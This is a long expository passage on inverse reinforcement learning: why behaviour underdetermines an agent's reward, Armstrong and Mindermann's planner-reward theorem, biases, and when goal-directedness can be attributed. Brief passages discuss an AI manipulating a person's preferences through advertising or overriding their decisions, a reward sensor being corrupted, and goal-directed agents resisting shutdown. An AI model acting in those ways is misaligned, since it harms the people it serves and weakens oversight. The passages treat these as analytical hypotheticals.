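This ambiguity does no harm as long as the lake doesn't change. If we have the right model of the noise, any reward function that fits the behaviour ranks all policies in the same order as the true reward function, so the STARC distance between the two is 0. Such a reward function can be enough in practice. Rawat and Rust describe a Google Maps project that inferred drivers' preferences from 110 million trips, using a model with 360 million parameters, and improved the quality of its suggested routes by 16 to 24 per cent.

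The three rewards also give the same prediction after some changes. If stripping brought a fine worth 2 tonnes, all three would predict sparing in 97 per cent of seasons, because the fine lowers each of them by the same amount and doesn't affect how the lake recovers. Rawat and Rust report that economists have found classes of predictions that don't depend on which of the rewards that fit the behaviour is the true one.

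The formula also contains the discount factor and the probabilities of the next states, so we need to know both. If we assumed that the fisher had a discount factor of 0, we would have to conclude that the fisher valued sparing for its own sake, since concern for next season could not explain it. Cao and colleagues point out that many methods of inverse reinforcement learning tacitly treat the agent as short-sighted in this way. Economists usually assume that people have rational expectations, meaning that their beliefs about the probabilities match the actual frequencies. Occasionally we can instead assume the reward and infer the beliefs. One study that Rawat and Rust cite assumed that professional tennis players want to win the game, and used their serves to infer how likely they thought each kind of serve was to succeed.

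### Assumptions that leave only one reward

Magnac and Thesmar showed that we can recover every reward if we already know the reward for one action in each state, called the anchor action. In Rust's study, the anchor action was replacing the engine, and its cost was the price of a new engine. The value of a state equals Q for the anchor action minus λ × ln π of that action, and Q for the anchor action is its known reward plus the discounted value of the next state. Together these give one equation for each state, and the unknowns are the values of the states. The equations have a single solution, and the differences in Q then give us the remaining rewards.

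If we know that sparing the lake brings in 5 tonnes when it is full and nothing when it is thin, we recover the fisher's reward. If we assume instead that stripping it is worth 0 in both states, we get the creature of habit's reward. Kang calls the anchor a normalisation that doesn't restrict the preferences the model can represent. Rawat and Rust object that a wrong anchor can fit the observed behaviour perfectly and still give wrong predictions elsewhere. The hatchery example supports their objection. We can set the zero of a utility function anywhere, but choosing a separate zero for each state amounts to a claim about how much the agent values one state compared with another.

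We could also assume that the reward depends only on the state. Cao and colleagues prove that if the result of each action is certain, the agent's behaviour then determines the reward up to a constant exactly when all states are linked. Two states are linked if the agent can reach either of them in one step from the same state, or if a chain of such links connects them. The lake meets this condition, because a fisher with a full lake can make it either full or thin next season. The only state-based reward that fits is 3 for a full lake and 0 for a thin one, up to a constant. So the data would single out the wrong reward, the warden's.

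This assumption is still useful when it is true. Adversarial inverse reinforcement learning trains a classifier to tell an expert's behaviour from a learner's, and splits the classifier's score into a reward and a shaping term. In an experiment described by Rawat and Rust, researchers disabled two legs of a simulated four-legged ant. An ant trained by a method that doesn't separate the two terms failed completely, while one that used the separated reward learned to crawl. But Kang shows that the guarantee for this method holds only if the reward depends only on the state, actions have deterministic results, the states are linked, and training reaches its exact optimum. If any of these conditions fails, the ambiguity can return.

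A deadline can also help tell the three agents apart. If the noisy fisher is about to retire and doesn't care what happens to the lake afterwards, only the immediate catch matters in the last season. The fisher then spares the lake 27 per cent of the time, compared with 82 per cent a season earlier. In the last season, the warden would spare it 50 per cent of the time and the creature of habit 82 per cent.

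### Watching the agent in several environments

We can also collect different observations instead of assuming more about the reward. Suppose we watch the noisy fisher before and after the hatchery opens, and the share of seasons in which the fisher spares the lake falls from 82 to 38 per cent, again in both states. The advantage of sparing has then fallen by 2, from 1.5 to −0.5. The hatchery raises the chance that a stripped lake is full next season from 0 to 0.8, and next season counts half, so this fall must be 0.4 times the difference in value between a full lake and a thin one. That difference is therefore 5. Since the fisher behaves the same way in both states, 5 is also the difference between the rewards for sparing a full lake and sparing a thin one. Before the hatchery opened, sparing had an advantage of half this difference, 2.5, from next season's lake. Its total advantage was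 only 1.5, so the immediate reward for stripping must be 1 higher than for sparing. These two differences in reward determine the fisher's rewards up to a constant.

Cao and colleagues prove that two environments, or sometimes just two discount factors, are generally enough to determine the reward function up to an additive constant. The condition is that shaping by a non-constant potential in one environment never changes the rewards in the same way as such shaping in the other.

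For agents that never err, Amin and Singh distinguish two kinds of ambiguity about the reward. Representational ambiguity arises because changes to the reward's unit and zero point make no difference to behaviour, and because a reward of zero everywhere fits any behaviour. Experimental ambiguity arises when two rewards explain the observed behaviour but would lead to different behaviour in another environment, as with the fisher and the warden. Observing the agent in new environments can remove only experimental ambiguity.

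They give the example of an agent in a maze that always takes the shortest path to a square x. It may care only about x, or it may also like a square y that it passes on the way. We can find out which by moving the walls. In one of their mazes, the agent goes to y when y is at most 4 steps away and x is at least 11, which also shows something about how much it wants each.

If rewards depend only on the state, an experimenter who could choose where each action leads could measure all of them. The experimenter would first let the agent choose between pairs of states to find the best and worst, then use gambles between those two to measure every other state, as we did with the traveller's utility for Bangkok. One environment can test many states at once, so fewer than 30 environments would be enough to measure the rewards of 1,000 states to within 0.01 on a scale from 0 to 1.

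Few experimenters have that much control. Amin and Singh also simulated an experimenter who could only build walls on a grid of 100 squares, with rewards of 0, 1 or 10. On average, even the best method that used a single maze was off by more than 5 on at least one square's reward. They prove that always picking the maze guaranteed to rule out the most candidate rewards takes only slightly more mazes than the best possible strategy.

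But a reward function that is zero everywhere still fits an optimal agent's behaviour after any number of experiments. Amin and Singh therefore require a method to succeed only if the agent's true reward isn't constant, which means assuming that the agent has some preferences.

More data from the same environment can't replace data from a second one. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour (2026), in *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, consider rewards that are weighted sums of known features. They prove that the squared error in the estimated weights is inversely proportional to the number of demonstrations, so four times as many demonstrations halve the error. However, their measure of error ignores differences in reward that don't affect behaviour, so more seasons at the original lake would never distinguish the fisher from the warden.

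### When the model of behaviour is slightly wrong

So far we have assumed that we know exactly how the agent turns its reward into a policy. In *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, Skalse and Abate (2024) ask what happens if we assume one model of behaviour and the agent follows another. They call the assumed model ε-robust to the true one if every reward function we might infer is within a distance ε of the agent's actual one. They also require that the error would be at most ε if the assumed model were right, that the agent never does anything the assumed model rules out, and that the two models differ. They mostly measure distance with a version of STARC. They work out exactly which differences between the models satisfy this definition, and conclude that a very mild mistake in the assumed model can lead to a very large error in the inferred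 reward.

Suppose, for example, that the fisher's discount factor is 0.5 but we think it is 0.49. We will then regard two rewards as equivalent if they differ by shaping with a factor of 0.49. Let the potential be 0 for a full lake and −1,000 for a thin one. The shaping subtracts 490 in the season before the lake is thin and adds 1,000 in the season when it is. At a discount factor of 0.49, these cancel out. At 0.5, the 1,000 is worth 500 a season earlier, so every thin season brings a net gain of 10. An agent that optimised this reward with the fisher's true discount factor would strip the lake every season, although by our calculation the reward fitted the fisher's behaviour perfectly. We could avoid this error by preferring small rewards, but that would be another assumption about what the fisher wants.

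Small errors in the observed policy can also change the reward we infer. If an agent strips the lake in one season in 1,000, we infer that sparing it is better by 6.9 (with λ = 1), compared with 9.2 if the agent strips it in one season in 10,000. We would have to watch for thousands of seasons to tell these two agents apart.

These are worst cases. Skalse and Abate cite experiments in which a wrong model of behaviour led to large errors in the inferred reward, but the errors shrank as the model improved. However, they doubt that any model of human behaviour will ever be exactly right. Most methods assume that people discount the future at a constant rate and are indifferent to risk, and good evidence contradicts both assumptions.

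### What competence in one environment shows about another

Knowing an agent's utility function may not be enough to predict what it will do in a new environment, because we also need to know what it expects to happen there. Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025), in *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, study agents that maximise expected utility according to an internal model of cause and effect. They assume that the agent is grounded, meaning that its model correctly predicts the results of every decision in the environment where we observe it. They also assume that we see those results, including the utility. They then ask which decisions we can rule out after the environment changes.

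For example, suppose a medical AI chooses between drugs A and B, and its utility is 1 if the patient recovers and 0 otherwise. From now on, every patient will also take a second medicine that gives them normal blood pressure. On drug A, 90 per cent of patients already had normal blood pressure, and 80 per cent of those recovered, which is 72 per cent of all patients on A. We don't know how many of the other 10 per cent the AI expects to recover with the second medicine, since they may differ in ways that nobody recorded. Its estimate of the recovery rate on A could therefore be anything from 0.72 to 0.82. If 90 per cent also had normal blood pressure on drug B, but only half of those recovered, its estimate for B is between 0.45 and 0.55, so the AI will not choose B.

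Now suppose that only 40 per cent of patients on each drug had normal blood pressure, with the same recovery rates among them. The ranges are then 0.32 to 0.92 for A and 0.2 to 0.8 for B. They overlap, so we can't rule out either drug. Bellot and colleagues prove that whenever their test fails to rule out a decision, some internal model fits everything we observed and makes that decision the best one. Watching the AI in several environments narrows the ranges if it is grounded in all of them.

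All this requires us to say exactly what will change. Bellot and colleagues prove that if the AI learns only that patients at the next hospital will differ in some respect, and not how, we can't rule out any decision, however well it did at the first hospital.

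## Inferring the goals of an agent that makes mistakes

A student starts writing a paper a month before the deadline, expects to need two weeks, and still hands it in late. People often underestimate how long a task will take, so we wouldn't conclude that the student wanted to be late. But an observer who assumes that the student plans correctly, apart from random slips, can't tell whether the student underestimated the work and wanted to finish earlier, or overestimated it and wanted to finish even later (Shah, Gundotra and colleagues, 2019, *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases*).

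Armstrong and Mindermann (2018), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, ask what we can infer about an agent's preferences when we don't know how rational it is. They split the agent into a reward function R, which represents what it wants, and a planner p, which turns any reward function into a policy, p(R). The planner includes all of the agent's skill, biases and errors. A planner-reward pair is compatible with a policy π if p(R) = π. To give the observer the best possible chance of inferring R, Armstrong and Mindermann assume that the observer knows the environment and the agent's whole policy, and so can predict every action.

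### Four explanations of a taste for cake

Suppose someone always takes cake when given a choice between cake and fruit. The table lists four pairs compatible with this behaviour, and what a helpful friend should bring to dinner in each case.

| Explanation | Reward for cake | Reward for fruit | Planner | What to bring |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rational cake-lover | 1 | 0 | takes whatever has the higher reward | cake |
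| Perverse cake-hater | −1 | 0 | takes whatever has the lower reward | fruit |
| Automaton | 0 | 0 | takes cake, whatever the rewards are | either |
| Weak-willed fruit-lover | 0 | 1 | adds 2 to the reward for cake because it is tempting, then takes whatever scores higher | fruit |

The cake-hater and the fruit-lover have identical preferences, because adding 1 to both of the cake-hater's rewards gives the fruit-lover's rewards. They differ only in their planners. The cake-lover has exactly the opposite preferences. An assistant that wanted the person to have cake would have an individual-alignment score of 1 if the person is a cake-lover, and 0 if the person is a cake-hater or a fruit-lover.

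Armstrong and Mindermann's first theorem is that for every policy π and every reward function R, some planner is compatible with both. To prove this, let p be the planner that returns π for every reward function, so that p(R) = π. The automaton has this planner, so it would take the cake whatever reward function we gave it. Knowing the policy therefore rules out no reward functions, and it rules out only those planners that never produce π.

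Watching a rational agent in new environments could remove some of the ambiguity about its goals, but this doesn't help with an agent that makes mistakes. Suppose the person orders fruit on Monday for Friday's dinner, then takes cake on Friday. Most of us would see this as weakness of will, but a rational agent that gets a reward of 1 for ordering fruit in advance and 1 for taking cake at the table would do the same. The proof still holds however many environments we include in the policy.

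### The regret that an assistant risks

If an AI has to choose the person's dessert and can't rule out any reward function, it can't avoid the risk of a large regret. Suppose it serves cake with probability q. Its expected regret is 1 − q if the person is a cake-lover and q if the person is a fruit-lover. The larger of these is always at least 1/2, which is the expected regret from tossing a coin, so no other choice of q does better in the worst case.

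*Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues, 2017) gives the general result for systems that observe rewards which may be wrong. For example, a robot's reward sensor might short-circuit in the shower and give the highest possible reading. If any reading could be wrong in any way, the robot can't tell whether it should stand in the shower or bake a cake.

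The proof pairs each reward function R with its reverse, −R. Under R, let M be the value of the best policy, m the value of the worst, and V the value of the policy the AI follows. The AI's regret is then M − V. Under −R, the best policy is worth −m and the AI's policy is worth −V, so its regret is V − m. The two regrets add up to M − m whatever the AI does, so at least one of them is half of M − m or more. For the R with the largest M − m, this difference is also the largest regret that any policy can have under any reward function, so the AI's worst-case regret is at least half of that maximum. *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022) illustrates this with two states, only one of which the true reward function rewards. The best an agent can do is alternate between them, which loses half of the attainable value.

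This is a worst case, and an AI that roughly knew the odds could do better. If people who prefer cake were nine times as common as people who prefer fruit, it could always serve cake and have an average regret of only 0.1. But the AI can't learn the odds from behaviour alone. To update on what a person does, it needs to know how likely that behaviour is under each reward function, which depends on how common the various planners are.

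We can define the reverse of a planner as one that treats every reward function R as the original would treat −R. The reversed planner with −R then behaves exactly like the original planner with R. If we initially consider every pair of planner and reward function as likely as its reverse, R and −R will remain equally likely after any number of observations, so every policy will have an expected reward of 0.

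### Why simple explanations don't help

Scientists often face many theories that fit their data, and they usually prefer the simplest. We might hope that "rational cake-lover" is simpler than "perverse cake-hater", and that the pair we would endorse for a real person is simpler than its rivals. Armstrong and Mindermann measure the complexity of a pair by its Kolmogorov complexity, which is the length of the shortest program that outputs it. They then build three degenerate pairs from the policy π:

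- a reward of 0 for everything, with a planner that always returns π
- a reward of 1 for whatever π does in each situation and 0 for anything else, with a greedy planner that takes the action with the highest immediate reward
- a reward of −1 for whatever π does and 0 for anything else, with a planner that takes the action with the lowest immediate reward

These extend the automaton, the cake-lover and the cake-hater to everything the person does. Each can be written as a program for π plus a few extra lines. No compatible pair can be much simpler than π, because we can always recover π by running the planner on the reward function. Suppose the shortest program for π has 1,000,000 bits, and that turning π into a degenerate pair, or any compatible pair back into π, adds at most 100 bits. Every compatible pair then needs at least 999,900 bits, and the degenerate pairs need at most 1,000,100,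 so each degenerate pair is within 200 bits of the simplest compatible pair.

Reversing a pair also adds little complexity. The reverse of the weak-willed fruit-lover is someone who gets −1 from fruit and 0 from cake, and whose planner flips the sign of both rewards, adds 2 for cake and takes whatever scores higher. This adds only two changes of sign to the program, so complexity gives us little reason to believe an explanation over its exact opposite.

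Unlike the first theorem, these results depend on the programming language. Armstrong and Mindermann prove them for any language in which it takes at most c bits to convert a compatible pair into a degenerate one or into its own reverse, and they call the language reasonable if c is small. Given this definition, the proofs are very short. The substantial claim is that ordinary languages are reasonable. This is plausible, since a greedy planner needs little more than a loop that compares rewards. But some languages are not reasonable, since we could design one in which the single character 0 stands for the explanation we endorse and every other explanation takes millions of characters. There is no generally accepted test for which languages should count.

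Even a small c may matter. The usual simplicity prior halves the probability of an explanation for each extra bit, so an explanation that is 10 bits longer is about 1,000 times less likely. The prior could therefore strongly favour a pair over its reverse. But which of the two it favoured might depend on whether the language had a shorter instruction for finding the largest number in a list or the smallest, which has nothing to do with what anyone wants.

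Armstrong and Mindermann also think that the explanation people would endorse is much more complex than the degenerate ones. They argue for this only informally, because a formal definition of a sensible explanation would already solve most of the problem. One argument is that the endorsed planner has to specify each bias in detail. In a well-known experiment, people thought about the last digits of their social security numbers before saying what they would pay for goods, and those with higher digits offered more. A full account would have to explain why this effect was stronger for chocolate than for wine, and how strong it is for each individual.

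They also argue that the policy doesn't contain this information, because people who see the same behaviour disagree about what is rational. Americans and Indians explained the same actions in systematically different ways. People also disagreed about which answer was rational when Paul Slovic and Amos Tversky asked them about choices like those in Allais's example, and some changed their minds after hearing an argument. Finally, people have searched for thousands of years for a simple theory of human rationality without finding one. These arguments make the conjecture plausible, but nobody has measured how large the difference in complexity is.

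Other measures of simplicity have similar problems. If we also count running time, the automaton does well, because it takes no longer to run than the policy itself. If we count only the complexity of the reward function, the automaton has the simplest one possible, and if we count only the planner, the greedy one is hard to beat. We could require the planner and the reward function to be about equally complex, which excludes all three degenerate pairs. But we could then treat the person as an automaton at lunch and as perfectly rational at dinner, and divide the complexity however we liked. (Vanessa Kosoy rejects the conclusion that inference is impossible, for reasons to do with when we can attribute a utility function to an agent at all.)

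### Tastes and mistakes in economics

Ten years earlier, Kőszegi and Rabin (2008), in *Choices, situations, and happiness*, had shown that choices alone can't reveal what makes people better off, even if everyone is perfectly rational. They let utility depend on what a person could have chosen as well as on what they chose. Suppose that someone would be happiest with an unavoidable, painful early death, less happy choosing cake when death was the alternative, and least happy choosing death over cake. This person always chooses cake, just like everyone else. Offering a choice between a menu with only death and a menu with both wouldn't help, because anyone who can pick the menu with cake already has a way to avoid death.

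Their theorem is that, for any record of choices and any menu, the record fits a rational person who is happiest facing that menu. Armstrong and Mindermann vary both the planner and the reward function, whereas this result keeps the planner perfectly rational and varies only the utilities. *Welfare and the Act of Choosing* lists more ordinary reasons why a menu might matter, including guilt, pride and anxiety about being responsible for the outcome.

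Mistakes raise the same difficulty. Suppose someone would be happier without sweets in the house but never gets rid of them. They may wrongly expect to resist temptation, or they may know they will give in but feel that getting rid of the sweets would be humiliating. Only the first explanation involves a mistake, but both predict the same choices. Measuring happiness can't settle the question either, because we never see how happy the person would have been had they chosen differently from the same menu. Kőszegi and Rabin conclude that we can distinguish mistakes from tastes only by psychological interpretation.

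This worries them less than it might, because they mainly want to know which situations are good for people. If we can measure happiness, we can compare people who have sweets in the house with people who don't, without deciding whether eating sweets is a mistake. That helps someone choose between policies already tried somewhere, but it doesn't help an AI choose between outcomes that nobody has experienced.

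They also describe how to infer a person's mistakes and preferences together. Suppose we offer a woman bets on a fair coin that has just landed heads three times. She prefers a bet that pays $85 for heads and $120 for tails to one that pays $120 for heads and $90 for tails, so she gives up money to have the larger prize on tails. After three tails, she gives up money to have the larger prize on heads. If she has seen no tosses, she takes whichever bet pays more overall. She apparently believes that tails is due after a run of heads, which is the gambler's fallacy.

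Then, after three heads, we offer her a choice between two bets on the next toss. The first gives her four apples for heads and four oranges for tails. The second gives her five oranges for heads and five apples for tails. She prefers the first. If she thinks tails is due, she is giving up a piece of fruit for what she believes is a better chance of oranges, so she must like oranges more than apples. If we ignored that belief, her choice would suggest that she prefers less fruit to more. *Revealed Mistakes and Revealed Preferences* (2008) sums up the example by saying that behaviour can reveal preferences that it doesn't implement.

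This inference depends on a dollar being worth the same to her whether the coin lands heads or tails, which is the assumption about prizes that Savage needed. Without it, we could say that she reasons perfectly and just enjoys betting against streaks. Kőszegi and Rabin reject this explanation because it is contrived and doesn't help explain her choices in other settings. They are surely right about coins. The case of a smoker is less clear, because the smoker may have underestimated the strength of addiction at 18 or may have thought that the pleasure was worth it.

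### Assumptions that observation can't supply

Armstrong and Mindermann call an assumption normative if it concerns which reward functions are likely or what counts as roughly rational behaviour, and we can't derive it from observations. They compare their result to David Hume's argument that we can't derive what ought to be from what is. People constantly judge what others want and when they are being irrational, and these judgements often agree. The theorem applies to people too, so they must be relying on shared assumptions. One attempt to state some of these is Lewis's principle of charity, that we should attribute to Karl roughly the desires that people like us would have in his place.

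We might do better by looking inside the agent. Armstrong and Mindermann imagine Alice playing poker against Bob. She has a full house, and Bob can beat it only with one particular pair of cards, but he is betting confidently. Alice calls. She may want to win money and think she will probably win, given the cards. Or she may want to flatter Bob by losing and think she will lose, given his confidence. The two reward functions are exact opposites but lead to the same action. If Alice were a computer program, we could read her code and see whether she called because she estimated a high chance of winning or a low one. But this works only if the variable labelled as her chance of winning represents that chance, and we have no such labels for the variables in a human brain.

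The choice of decomposition also determines what counts as manipulation. Suppose an AI shows someone an advertisement and they start buying cake. Their policy includes what they do after seeing advertisements, so one compatible pair describes a rational person who wants cake after seeing the advertisement. Another describes someone who still wants fruit, but whose planner fails afterwards. Armstrong and Mindermann define overriding someone's preferences as putting them in a situation where their own policy has high regret, so the AI has done this only under the second pair.

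An AI that is uncertain between the two might still advertise. It could make the person want something very easy to provide, and the small chance that this new want is genuine might outweigh the likely loss. Even an AI that is sure the person wants fruit could score higher under this reward function by taking over their decisions and making them eat it. Armstrong and Mindermann note that their framework does not yet account for self-determination.

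### Listing the possible biases

Predicting people better won't provide the missing assumptions. Christiano argues in *The easy goal inference problem is still hard* that we also need to separate the good part of human decisions from the bad part if we want an AI to act better than the people it learns from. One way is to write down which mistakes people make.

Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman (2016), in *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents*, model people who may have false beliefs and who discount the future hyperbolically. A hyperbolic discounter divides the utility of an outcome d days away by 1 + kd, where k measures impatience. If k is 1, $110 tomorrow is worth only 55 now, so the person would rather have $100 today. But $100 in 30 days is worth 3.23 and $110 in 31 days is worth 3.44, so they now plan to wait for the $110, but will switch to the $100 when day 30 comes.

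In their main example, a person walks to lunch in a town with a vegetarian café and two branches of a doughnut shop. Someone who doesn't foresee their own impatience may set out for the café but go into a doughnut shop on the way, while someone who does may take a longer route to avoid the shop. The program tries many combinations of utilities, beliefs, impatience and randomness, and calculates how likely each makes the observed routes. In one test, the person ate doughnuts on two days out of three and took the long way round to the café on the other. The program gave a probability of 0.59 that the person preferred the café. A model without hyperbolic discounting assigned them a preference for doughnuts and treated the detour as random.

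The result depends on assuming that the person makes only the kinds of mistake on the list, and that the utilities before discounting are what the person really wants, so that giving in to a doughnut counts as a mistake. Evans and colleagues tested the method by asking 50 people what they thought, and 54 per cent also inferred a preference for the café. The margin of error was 7 percentage points, so the true figure could be about half. Even a clear majority would have shown only that people share the assumptions built into the program.

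If we know someone's bias, that bias may even make their preferences easier to infer. *Human irrationality* (2021) gives the example of a grid with a dangerous hole near two rewards. A rational person would keep away from the hole whichever reward was larger, but an optimist would risk it to reach the larger one. *Uncertain Decisions Facilitate Better Preference Learning* (2021) studies people who make yes-or-no decisions without knowing all the facts. It gives conditions under which we can infer exactly how they weigh one kind of error against the other, even if they don't decide optimally.

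### Learning the biases from data

Shah and colleagues tried to learn the planner instead of specifying it. They trained a neural network to take a map and a set of rewards and return a policy, and then searched for the rewards that would make the network reproduce the observed behaviour. Their first assumption was that a person plans in the same way in similar environments. They consider this a strong assumption, since people probably have different biases in different tasks, but it isn't strong enough to identify the rewards, because an agent that always maximises R behaves exactly like one that always minimises −R.

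They therefore added one of two further assumptions. In one version, they knew the rewards for some of the tasks and used these to learn the planner. In the other, they assumed that the person was close to optimal, and trained the network to plan optimally before adjusting it to fit the person's behaviour. They tested both versions on simulated agents in 14-by-14 grids. Some agents were optimal, and others were short-sighted, over- or underconfident, or impatient in the ways that Evans and colleagues describe. Half of them also chose partly at random. The table shows how much of the available reward an optimal planner would collect using the inferred rewards, averaged over all the agents.

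| Assumption about the agent | Share of available reward |
|---|---|
| It is optimal | 67.0% |
| It is noisily rational | 79.7% |
| Learned planner, with 7,000 tasks where the rewards are known | 89.5% |
| Learned planner that starts out optimal | 86.4% |
| Learned planner with no assumption about rationality | 2.6% |

For every type of agent, the version in the last row predicted actions in new mazes better than any other method. It was right 62 to 73 per cent of the time, compared with 56 to 64 per cent for the version that started out optimal. So the method that predicted behaviour best was almost useless for finding out what the agents wanted, as we would expect from Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem.

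The network also planned less accurately than an exact algorithm. When the agent was optimal, an exact planner achieved 98.1 per cent of the available reward, compared with about 87 per cent for the learned planners. Shah and colleagues conclude that this loss outweighs the benefit of learning biases, and recommend combining data with what we already know about human biases. But the exact planner achieved only 8.7 per cent when the agent was optimal apart from some randomness, so whether learning the planner is worthwhile depends on how wrong our assumptions would otherwise be.

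### Recent methods for imperfect demonstrators

More recent work has tried to weaken the assumption that people are nearly optimal. In *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator*, Kim, Deshmukh and colleagues (2026) learn about a goal shared by several people who pursue it imperfectly. Their method needs only an upper limit on each person's regret, not a model of their mistakes, and it keeps every reward function under which nobody exceeds their limit.

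Suppose the rewards for cake and fruit must add up to 1, and someone who always takes cake has a regret of at most 0.2. The reward for fruit can then be at most 0.6. If a second person with the same goal and the same limit on regret always takes fruit, the reward for fruit must also be at least 0.4. Adding people can only narrow this range. The paper proves that with enough variety among them, we can recover a reward function that makes the best policy optimal, even if none of them comes close to following that policy.

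The inference depends entirely on the declared limits. If both people are fruit-lovers, with a reward of 0.9 for fruit and 0.1 for cake, the one who takes cake has a regret of 0.8. A declared limit of 0.2 would then exclude the true reward function, and nothing in that person's behaviour would show that the limit was wrong. The remaining range may also include a reward function that gives every action the same reward, as it does here at 0.5, so the method needs further rules to choose between the candidates.

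Kim, Jeong and colleagues (2026), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with State-Dependent Foresight for Human Decision-Making*, assume instead that people have a single reward function but look only a limited number of steps ahead, which varies with the situation. They tested this on data from 52 people crossing a simulated road, and on public data from an earlier study of 47 people overtaking cars on a simulated motorway. Their method correctly predicted 64.7 per cent of actions on the road and 71.8 per cent on the motorway, compared with 54.9 and 62.9 per cent for a standard method that assumes unlimited foresight. The inferred foresight also correlated with self-reported anxiety and impulsivity, which suggests that it measures something real about how people plan. However, the inferred reward function was consistent with the standard method's, and better predictions are not evidence that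 either function represents what the participants wanted.

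## When behaviour justifies attributing a utility function at all

To infer what an agent wants from its behaviour, we have to assume that it wants something. We can predict how a rock will roll down a hill without assuming that it wants anything, yet we can easily write down a utility function that rolling downhill maximizes. If everything has a utility function in this sense, we learn nothing about an AI from being told that it has one.

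### Rewarding exactly what the agent does

The reward that Armstrong and Mindermann paired with the greedy planner, 1 for whatever the agent does and 0 for anything else, also works for agents that plan ahead. No policy can get more than 1 at each step, so any policy that doesn't involve chance is optimal for its own version of this reward. (If a wrong action could earn the agent extra steps, we can give 0 for every step after the first wrong action.)

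Like the zero reward, a constant utility function fits any behaviour. *Causal Foundations of Collective Agency* (2026) points out that if we model something as maximising a constant, we avoid false predictions only by making no informative ones.

Rohin Shah, one of the researchers who tried to learn people's biases from data, drew on the triviality argument to claim that we can't conclude that a system is goal-directed just because it maximises a utility function. He was answering a common line of reasoning about advanced AI. According to this reasoning, an agent that violates the axioms of expected utility can lose money for nothing, like the traveller who pays to go round a cycle of cities. A very intelligent agent would notice and correct this, so it would maximise expected utility, and agents that maximise a slightly wrong utility function are dangerous. *Comment on Coherence arguments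 do not imply goal directed behavior* summarises Shah's answer in two premises: every behaviour maximises some utility function, and not every behaviour is goal-directed.

A robot that does nothing but twitch maximises a utility function that rewards each twitch, and nobody can exploit it through a cycle of trades because it never trades. It has no tendency to gather resources or resist being switched off, whereas a robot that chose its actions to twitch as much as possible over many years might do both.

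Grace (2021), in *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior*, rejects Shah's conclusion. She uses "goal-directed" to mean consistently doing whatever makes certain favoured outcomes more likely. One reason to expect such behaviour is that developers often reward AIs for what they achieve, which penalises AIs that run in circles. Shah agrees that people will probably build goal-directed systems, but argues that this follows from facts about people and training, not from the axioms alone.

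A comment on *What are we assuming about utility functions?* rejects three ways of excluding the contrived functions. The first is to require utility functions to be simple, but human values are complicated. The second is to allow only functions of the present state of the world, but people also care about the past. The third is to require a function that people can understand, but an AI that had worked out what octopuses value might pursue something very strange to us.

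The first objection applies only to a fixed limit on complexity. We could instead require the utility function to be much simpler than the behaviour it explains. A person's values may be complicated, but a full account of what they would do in every situation is probably far more complicated.

### The intentional stance

This requirement develops an idea from the philosopher Daniel Dennett, who distinguished several strategies for predicting what something will do. From the physical stance, we use the laws of physics and what we know about the thing's parts. From the design stance, we ask what it was built to do. From the intentional stance, we treat it as a rational agent, work out what it ought to believe and want, and predict that it will act accordingly. Dennett holds that we are justified in attributing beliefs and desires to something when doing so helps us predict its behaviour.

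*Agents and Devices* (Orseau, McGill and Legg, 2018) compares mechanical and goal-based descriptions of three systems. If we say that a falling stone wants to reach the ground, we still have to explain why it follows a parabola, whereas Newton's laws give the path directly. A thermostat is a borderline case, because "it turns on the heating when the room is too cold" and "it wants the room to be warm enough" are about equally simple. A mechanical description of a neural network from the Go program AlphaGo would be a huge list of apparently arbitrary numbers, while "it wants to win at Go" is short and predicts a lot, even if the network plays each move without looking ahead.

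The intentional stance is optional, and *Formalising the intentional stance 2* (2025) notes that we can usually interpret a system as an agent in many different ways. *Math for AI safety* (2026) says that the stance is increasingly useful for AI agents, but that we still lack definitions of "goal" and "belief" precise enough to measure an AI's goals and beliefs. Several researchers have proposed partial answers.

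### Agents and devices

Orseau and colleagues compare two kinds of explanation. A device responds to its inputs according to a fixed rule, and an agent does what is best for some goal, apart from occasional errors. We start by giving each kind a probability of 1/2, then calculate how likely the observed behaviour is under each, averaging over all the rules or all the goals. Bayes' rule then gives

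P(agent) = P(behaviour if agent) / (P(behaviour if agent) + P(behaviour if device))

They tested this on a triangle that moves around a grid with walls and four coloured balloons. Described as an agent, the triangle wants to reach one of the balloons; described as a device, it chooses each move according to its last move and what is in front of it. There are about 10¹⁴ deterministic rules of the second kind. The odds in the table follow from the likelihoods they report.

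| What the triangle did | Better explanation | Odds |
|---|---|---|
| Ran in circles for 25 steps | device | over 200 million to 1 |
| Went straight to a balloon | agent | about 940 to 1 |
| Took 66 steps to reach a balloon 36 steps away | agent | about 98,000 to 1 |
| Moved at random for 100 steps | device | about 12 to 1 |

A system doesn't have to be efficient to count as an agent. The balloon in the third row was hard to reach, so even a clumsy route to it was strong evidence of a goal. In another test, the triangle headed for one balloon and then turned towards a different one. The device explanation was better if agents in the model could never change goals, but the agent explanation was better by a wide margin when Orseau and colleagues allowed occasional changes.

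These results depend on a short list of goals and a simple kind of device. Ideally we would consider every possible program as a device, with shorter programs more probable. But one such program contains a planner and a goal, and behaves exactly like the agent. The device explanation is then longer than the agent explanation only by the length of the planner, which limits the odds in favour of "agent" to an amount that depends on the programming language. Orseau and colleagues suggest also penalising devices for computing time. Their model doesn't penalise agents for the time they spend planning, however, so everything might then look like an agent. To compensate, they suggest doubling the penalty for the length of an agent's utility function, though nothing in the theory shows that doubling is the right correction.

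### How well a goal predicts behaviour

In *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024) ask how much better we can predict a system's behaviour by assuming that it pursues a given goal than by guessing at random. They don't compare agents with devices.

Suppose a mouse stands in the middle of a grid, with cheese to its left or right, and moves towards the cheese 80 per cent of the time. We hypothesise that the mouse gets a utility of 1 for reaching the cheese and −1 for missing it. We predict its behaviour from this hypothesis using the noisily rational model from earlier, with whatever amount of noise fits best. This model is the most random policy that achieves a given expected utility, so we assume as little as possible about the mouse beyond how well it does.

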